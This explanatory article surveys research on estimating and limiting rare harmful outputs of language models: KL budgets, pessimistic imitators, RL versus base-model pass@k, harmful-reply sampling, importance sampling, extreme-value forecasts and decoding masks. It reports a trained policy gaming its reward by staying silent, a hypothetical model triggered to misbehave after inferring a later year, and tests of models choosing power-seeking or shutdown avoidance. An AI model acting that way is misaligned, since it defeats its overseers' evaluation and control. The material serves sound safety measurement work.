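With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the two exchanged empty lines for a steady reward. The policy also learned to use single instead of double line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not force complete silence, but it spent nearly all its budget on moving towards it. (The researchers left out one of the four runs with this budget because its reward stayed low.)

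Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contained several empty lines, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the limit on total divergence the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, although the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look at the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. A total of 20 nats is enough for a policy to always follow a pattern that has a probability of 1 in 500 million under the base model.

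GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the trained teacher better than the base model in 15.3% of comparisons with a budget of 10 nats and in 11.3% with 20 nats. So training made the teacher worse even with the smaller budget.

The experimental result is weaker than the theory in three ways. Staying silent with a student is rude but not dangerous. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff inductor, which no computer could run exactly. The researchers also acknowledge that the silent policy's simplicity did not come from maximising the reward, so the experiment didn't test their claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple.

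They argue that silent teachers must be rarer among real people than in the base model, because it seems implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers (e^10 is about 22,000) would keep ignoring a student in this way. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it. The experiment does show that an optimiser can find a simple pattern that is rare under the base policy and make it common while keeping the total divergence from that policy small.

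### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to remedy this by changing the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed a deliberately pessimistic one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers only the hypotheses with a high enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

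Suppose three hypotheses remain. They give action A probabilities of 40%, 30% and 0%, and action B probabilities of 60%, 70% and 100%. The imitator never chooses A by itself, chooses B with probability 60%, and asks for help with probability 40%.

If the hypotheses considered include the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator is to choose it. A KL budget measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives that action a probability of exactly zero, and so does any policy within a finite KL budget of the imitator.

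This zero is guaranteed only if the true description is in the set of hypotheses the imitator considers. Let w be the initial weight of the true description, and let α be the threshold for considering a hypothesis. The probability that the true description never leaves the set is at least 1 − α/w, which is 90% for w = 0.01 and α = 0.001. A lower α raises this bound but brings in more hypotheses, which disagree more often, so the imitator has to ask for help more often. Because the true description may be missing from the set, an action that is impossible under the imitator may still have a positive probability in a risk assessment.

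The imitator never stops asking completely, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it asks less and less often. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of all its probabilities of asking is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12).

This bound can be enormous. In a toy example, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses, 17 possible actions and α = 10^−14. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. In this small case, the imitator asked for help far less often than that, about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client left the agency.

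A further theorem covers unwanted events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. It gives an upper bound on the probability of such an event under the imitator, provided that the true description stays in the set. The bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but very slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α above, it falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability is below about 10^−730,000. The bound therefore gives no useful protection against an ordinary rare event, such as one with a probability of one in a billion. In practice, the theorem is most useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

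The guarantees apply only to this imitator, and nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. They also require one of the imitator's hypotheses to describe the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the imitator, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible. They acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass human abilities.

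There is also an informal argument that ordinary imitation is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An advanced imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation of any human, and training discourages poor imitations. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, much more dangerous.

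One objection is that "achieve the goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first by mistake. The reply is that the imitator has to account for all its data, and a hypothesis that people act like humans in most situations but optimally in a few is needlessly complicated.

This is consistent with Theorem 1, even though the theorem depends on such hypotheses. Their extra complexity gives them a very small weight, such as 2^−100, so the imitator will almost certainly never act on them if we only sample from it. This is much less reassuring if we use the imitator as the base policy for an optimiser, which may be able to make the switch with certainty at a KL divergence of 69 nats from the imitator.

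### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Researchers have also disagreed about how far reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their base policies in practice. The dispute concerns training in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

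Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, whereas learning from a stronger model's worked solutions can extend that range.

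Because a base model might reach the right answer by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. The researchers acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their finding is informative because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

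*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as within a model's "empirical support" if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check, rather than counting every solution with a probability above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, the same formula as for best-of-n selection. When s = 1/n, a model misses the question about 37% of the time, so the same model could appear to gain or lose the question from one test to the next.

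They then compared models question by question. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved in the test, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the benefit came from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL version solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

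Training also made some solutions less probable. For competition problems that neither model solved, Wu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, rose from 8.76 to 14.91 after training. With those perplexities, a 100-token passage would be about 10^23 times less probable after training, though still not impossible.

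Both teams sampled with top-p = 0.95, which gave some outputs a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that, at one step, the sampling distribution gives 97% to a wrong token and 3% to the token that every correct solution needs. The cut-off removes the second token, so the model will never solve the problem, however many times it tries. If training raises the 3% to 10%, the cut-off keeps the token, and solving the problem goes from impossible to merely unlikely under the test's decoding rule.

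Conversely, training that concentrates the probabilities may push useful tokens below the cut-off. That may explain some of the losses, but probably not all. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL developers argue that the pattern appears only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend its abilities elsewhere. Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and that reinforcement learning looks better when the reasoning must also be right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts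 Yue and colleagues in its title, for training with a curriculum, which usually means a planned progression from easier to harder problems.

Training could plausibly bring such solutions within reach by improving the individual steps first. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of a full solution is then 10^−10, so training on this problem alone would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. But if training on easier problems first raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the probability of a full solution rises to 35%. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that some of ProRL's gains came from helping the model combine skills it already had but used unreliably, and that some may come from writing answers in the format the checking program expects.

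Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions. With 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The losses therefore come at least partly from the training method and not from a fixed limit of the base model.

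Both teams tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show what larger training runs can do. The ten-step example suggests that a developer who finds no dangerous output in 1,000 samples from a base model cannot assume such output will stay that rare after further training, especially if the training rewards the separate skills the output requires.

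## Counting and estimating rare outputs

Even if a model gets no further training, 1,000 samples without a dangerous output are weak evidence that it will produce none across billions of requests. If each request independently leads to a dangerous output with probability p, the chance of at least one in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the expected number is np.

The two quantities are nearly equal when np is small, but only the expected number can exceed 1. The table shows both for a failure rate of one in a million.

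| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. They treat the expected number of failures per day as approximately equal to the probability of at least one. The service would fail once a day on average, as they say, but about 37% of days would pass without a failure.

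The expected number of failures is still np even if they cluster, for instance because many users run into the same flaw. Clustering usually makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a test of n independent trials finds no failure. The failure rate may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit for it. The limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

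(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were above this limit, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

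After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. Even at 95% confidence, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure to support a claim that a model fails less than once in a billion uses.

The limit applies only to the kind of trial in the test. If testers draw 10,000 replies to one prompt, they learn about the failure rate for that prompt only. Drawing one reply to each of 10,000 prompts from real use lets them estimate the average failure rate across such prompts, which may be low even if one prompt fails half the time.

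The remaining uncertainty matters more when more people use the system. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing site's collection of figures, still lists this as the latest official daily number. The true number is probably higher by now. The page also reports more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, up from over 700 million in mid-2025, and OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up.

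A test usually covers one kind of request, so its result should be multiplied only by the number of requests of that kind. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at about one message in ten, or 250 million a day. If a model answered 10,000 representative tutoring questions without a serious error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 serious errors per 10,000 messages, or 75,000 a day. The true number could be anywhere from zero to that limit. To lower the limit to one serious error a day, the developer would need the model to answer 750 million questions without one.

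The same test is far more reassuring for rare kinds of request. Suppose one in a million of the 2.5 billion daily messages asks for help with a certain weapon. That makes 2,500 requests a day, so a clean test on 10,000 such requests would allow at most 0.75 failures a day, or about 270 a year. Multiplying the same failure rate by all 2.5 billion messages would give 750,000 failures a day, a million times too high.

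### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how often models with safety training give harmful replies when given the same request many times. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing refusals, and added no jailbreak. Each of five open models gave one reply to each request under greedy decoding and 10,000 replies under sampling at temperature 1. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

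| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points with 10,000 samples. A test with one reply per request can therefore miss a difference that matters once many people make the same request.

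The last column gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so a request that got one counts as much as a request that got 5,000. With enough samples, any of these models would give a harmful reply to every request, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is informative only because real users could together make 10,000 attempts.

The comparison also changes both the decoding rule and the number of replies. One random reply per request would have been a fairer starting point than one greedy reply. But the share rose steadily as the researchers drew more random samples, so the decoding rule cannot account for the whole difference.

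### How much the judge could get wrong

The judge was a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to score replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. With so many replies, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to a request. A model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail on about 63% of requests, almost the same as the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

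The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer errors than this. If its errors were spread evenly over all requests and models, it is unlikely to have flagged more than one harmless reply in 50,000, because at a higher rate, false flags alone would have exceeded the 17.9% of requests flagged for Olmo. Errors at that rate could explain all of Olmo's result, but not the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

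The errors may not be spread evenly across models, however. Models refuse in different words, and the judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they report neither a false-positive rate nor a human check of the flagged replies. They print one flagged reply, which scored exactly 0.75. In it, Llama-3.1-8B warns that making a fake passport is illegal, then begins to list general steps for doing so. A person would have to read the details that follow to judge whether such a reply would help a forger.

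A person could get a first estimate of the error rate in an hour or two by reading one flagged reply for each of Olmo's 56 or so requests. The judge may also have missed some harmful replies, so the true shares could be higher than the table shows.

### Importance sampling

A tester who samples directly needs about a million replies to measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10%, since the relative error is roughly 1/√(np) for n replies and a rate of p. Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed by drawing them from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful replies more often. The tester then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

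Let π(x) be the probability of reply x under the target model, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and h(x) a function that is 1 if the judge considers x harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful reply is

Σ π(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [π(x) / q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the proposal. With k such replies, x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ [π(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

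Software can compute both probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens.

Suppose the target gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the proposal does so 20% of the time. If the proposal makes every harmful reply 2,000 times as probable as it is under the target, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000. Among 1,000 replies from the proposal, about 200 will be harmful, and the estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Its relative error is about 6%. A tester who drew 1,000 replies from the target would find no harmful replies 90% of the time, and would need about 2.5 million replies for the same precision.

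Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. A proposal might make one kind of harmful reply a million times as probable and barely change the probability of another kind. The few sampled replies of the second kind then have much larger weights and dominate the average. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

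The ideal proposal would produce only the target's harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target does. Every reply would then have the same weight, equal to the probability the tester wants, and a single sample would give the exact answer. But building this proposal usually requires solving the original problem first. The researchers instead changed the target's internal activations so that it refused less often, while keeping it close enough to the original to limit the variation in weights. An automatic search chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model.

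The proposal must also give a positive probability to every harmful reply that the target can give, or no number of samples will include that reply. It can leave out other replies because they contribute nothing to the sum. A proposal with a top-p cut-off could fail this condition even though both models end in softmax. If the proposal can give a reply that the target's own cut-off excludes, the estimate is still correct, because that reply has a weight of zero.

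Even when the condition holds, the estimate is correct only on average over many tests, and the single estimate a tester normally has can be badly wrong. If the target gives a kind of harmful reply that the proposal almost never gives, most tests will miss it and produce an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test will include it with a huge weight and produce one that is too high.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes and may magnify them. If the proposal refuses less often than the target, each refusal it produces has a weight above 1. For example, if the target refuses 99% of the time and the proposal 2% of the time, a typical refusal has a weight of about 50. If the judge wrongly flagged one such refusal as harmful among 1,000 samples, the estimated rate of harm would rise by about 5 percentage points.

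The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, excluding requests for which direct sampling found no harmful replies. The check covers probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but it is rough at that level. Even 10 harmful replies in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

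### How far rewording moves the estimates

Estimates that take less compute made it possible to compare many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it for jailbreaks. Many paraphrases changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 1.3 × 10^−7 to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase, a factor of about two million. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.15%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from exactly zero to 14%. The zero estimate means only that the judge flagged none of the replies sampled from the proposal, and nothing in the model's structure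 ruled out a harmful reply.

The smallest of these estimates are unreliable. A probability of 5 × 10^−12 is too small to check by direct sampling, and the estimate may be that low only because the proposal missed the model's most likely ways of giving a harmful reply. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the rise. The researchers therefore tested 100 requests by direct sampling, with 100 replies to each wording, and still found a large effect. The original wording produced at least one harmful reply for 11% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 5% with Phi-4 and 17% with Qwen2.5-7B. With the worst paraphrase, these shares rose to 61%, 31% and 64%.

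Some of the paraphrases ask for something slightly different from the original. One original asks for help disputing a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into a refund, and its paraphrase leaves out the trick. A model that helps with the paraphrase may be responding sensibly to a milder request.

An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk after release, when users will choose their own. The researchers suggest estimating the probability for many wordings and using the results to predict the worst one. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. Among n new queries from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

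1 − F(τ)^n.

If 99.9% of queries are below τ, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had paraphrases in the 30%. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but new requests may be harder to predict. The method cannot predict anything worse than the worst query used to estimate F, because the estimated F is already 100% there.

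### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the queries a developer has tested to rarer ones. They call the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly, but must forecast Q(100,000).

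The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume the shape called Gumbel for a transformed probability,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If the tail has this shape, ψ increases in a straight line with ln n. This is equivalent to a power law,

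−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

Suppose the level for one query in 100 is 10^−6 and the level for one in 1,000 is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law it shrinks by a third again each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
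|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.2 | 6.5% |

A developer who saw no probability above 0.01% in the test would thus expect one of about 6.5% among a million queries.

In their main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests as a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

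The extreme-value forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to ψ for all the queries in the test set, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, so these large misses must have mostly concerned very small probabilities.

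Underestimating is usually worse for safety than overestimating. The extreme-value method underestimated in 34% of cases, and the simpler method in 72%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one random reply. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the aggregate risk is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), or 1 − (1 − p)^n when all the probabilities are equal. It can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce the behaviour. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the aggregate risk is 99.3%. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

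These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence for each substance, because the network can compute that in a single pass, so the same instructions in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or 500 replies to each query and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere, which is still a crude test of whether the instructions would work. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly identified whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

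The method also did well for choices that nobody had tried to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), then used them when asking the same model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

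The forecasts depend on only the ten worst test queries, so an unusual test set can throw them off. They also rely on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of queries differ, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. They expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries, but their experiments covered at most about three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to 2.5 billion messages would take more than six. If one query in ten million triggers a separate flaw that none of the test queries touches, a line through the ten worst test queries cannot reflect it.

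### One in a billion inputs

Research on low-probability estimation aims at rarer events and randomizes the input, whereas Angell and colleagues fix the request and let the reply vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw the input at random from a stated distribution, use greedy decoding, and estimate how often a chosen token is the model's first output token.

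They study such small probabilities because they are concerned with worst-case behaviour. An input that is one in a billion under the test distribution may become common after release if conditions change. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in the news articles they show it, but a capable model might notice that the other details don't fit. If the testers randomise the details they are unsure of, such as who is president, a few of the articles may be convincing. An estimation method might then detect the danger even if the testers never see a convincing article.

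It may be possible to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves only on texts whose hash begins with 100 zeros. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits, and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. A random text has such a hash with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30, and nobody knows how to find such a text. But anyone who understood the model's internal computation could see the condition and calculate the probability from it.

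An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should be a good guide to its probability under a more hostile one. Hilton replied that training against hostile inputs has the same difficulty, since somebody must first think of plausible situations, but he was not sure this was a good answer. Someone else asked how testers would find a distribution that contains the trigger, and Hilton gave the example of randomised details.

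The experiments were much simpler than these examples. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions in which each token was independent of the others. They chose output tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each estimation method about as much computation as 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. Sampling that many inputs directly would usually miss the chosen token, since even one with a probability of 10^−5 would appear only 0.66 times on average. To check the estimates, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

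They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling uses the model's gradients to draw inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then reweights them. Activation extrapolation uses the network's activations, the numbers inside it, on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would take values that produce the token.

The best version of activation extrapolation splits the last activation vector for each input into two parts. One part lies along a single direction linked to the target token, and the other contains everything else. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real vectors into n² artificial ones. With 2^16 inputs, this gives 2^32 combinations, the same number as the reference runs. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

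Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this splitting method and then direct sampling. But importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the token, so it would fail on the hash example. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this work as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deception by AI systems. The center has since turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights. Its central conjecture, as Hilton describes it, is that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

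### When the estimate is zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of methods depends on how one scores their errors. The importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when the estimate is zero but the true probability is positive, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Nobody has those probabilities outside an experiment, so the adjusted results may make importance sampling look more useful than it would be in practice.

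An estimate of zero also doesn't show whether a token rarely ranks first or never can. The linear test of Grivas and colleagues can prove that a token can never rank first, because it examines the output layer itself instead of a sample of inputs.

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. If the true probability is r and the estimate is s, the score is

∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = s.

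The score is zero if the estimate is right and positive otherwise. The small number ε keeps the score finite when s is zero. The setting α determines how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε close to zero and α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same score as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the low estimate's score is almost five times the high one's. An extra weight for each token makes a tenfold error count about the same at a probability of 10^−9 as at 10^−5.

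They also introduce an estimation method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it can estimate nine successive probabilities of one in ten and multiply them. The method starts with many activation vectors and scores each by how far the target token's logit is below the highest other logit. It keeps the vectors with the smallest gaps, makes varied copies of them with gaps no larger, and repeats this until the target token has the highest logit.

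On the benchmark from Wu and Hilton, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat all the others for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the splitting method for the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, the splitting method did better than the new one because it tends to overestimate. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than about investigating false alarms may therefore reasonably prefer the splitting method, even though it is less accurate.

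The new method draws activation vectors from a simplified distribution fitted to real ones, and some of the vectors it finds may not correspond to any text. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as a diagnostic aid, not a certificate of safety. All the results for probabilities near 10^−9 are for single-token outputs from networks with at most four layers, given random strings of unrelated tokens as input. Harmful answers from a large model run to hundreds of tokens, and Angell and colleagues could check their estimates for such answers against direct sampling only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000.

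## Making an output impossible by design

All these estimates leave some positive probability of the output. A developer who needs that probability to be zero has to add something that rules out the output regardless of what the network computes. This could be a mask on tokens or actions, a program that checks each action against a formal model, an agent design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions, or a proof about the network itself. Each excludes a precisely defined set of outputs, which rarely matches the harm people are worried about.

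### Masks on tokens and actions

A mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens or actions to minus infinity before softmax, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves. Many programmers use a large negative number instead, and rounding makes the resulting probability zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −10^8 as an example.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game and compared masking invalid actions with penalising them. Penalties worked on the smallest map, where the agent trained with the best penalty setting learned to harvest everything and almost never pick an invalid unit. On the largest map, penalised agents earned at most 0.5 points on average, while masked agents earned 40.

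After the mask was removed, the trained agents' score on the largest map fell to about 17. They picked an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. A mask gives the forbidden logits a gradient of zero, so training never pushes them down, which is why the agents had not learned to avoid invalid units.

For text, the set of forbidden tokens changes at every step. Grammar-constrained decoding tracks the text so far and allows only tokens that can still lead to a string in a formal grammar. For example, if the grammar describes JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, a comma or a closing brace may follow `{"name": "Ann"`, but a letter may not.

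A fixed grammar cannot check whether a name refers to anything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, therefore update the mask during generation, so that a database query can name only columns that exist and a program can use only variables it has already declared. They point out that prompting and fine-tuning can at best make invented names unlikely. In their tests, the share of database queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. A query can still name the wrong column, as long as that column exists. Text generation was 17.3% slower on average than without constraints.

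A mask also doesn't guarantee that the output ends. JSON allows spaces between elements, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes produce them endlessly. If a length limit cuts the output off, the result is malformed. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a mask that prevents this by allowing only tokens after which a valid ending still fits within the limit. With the formats tested, it affected at most the last 17 to 38 tokens.

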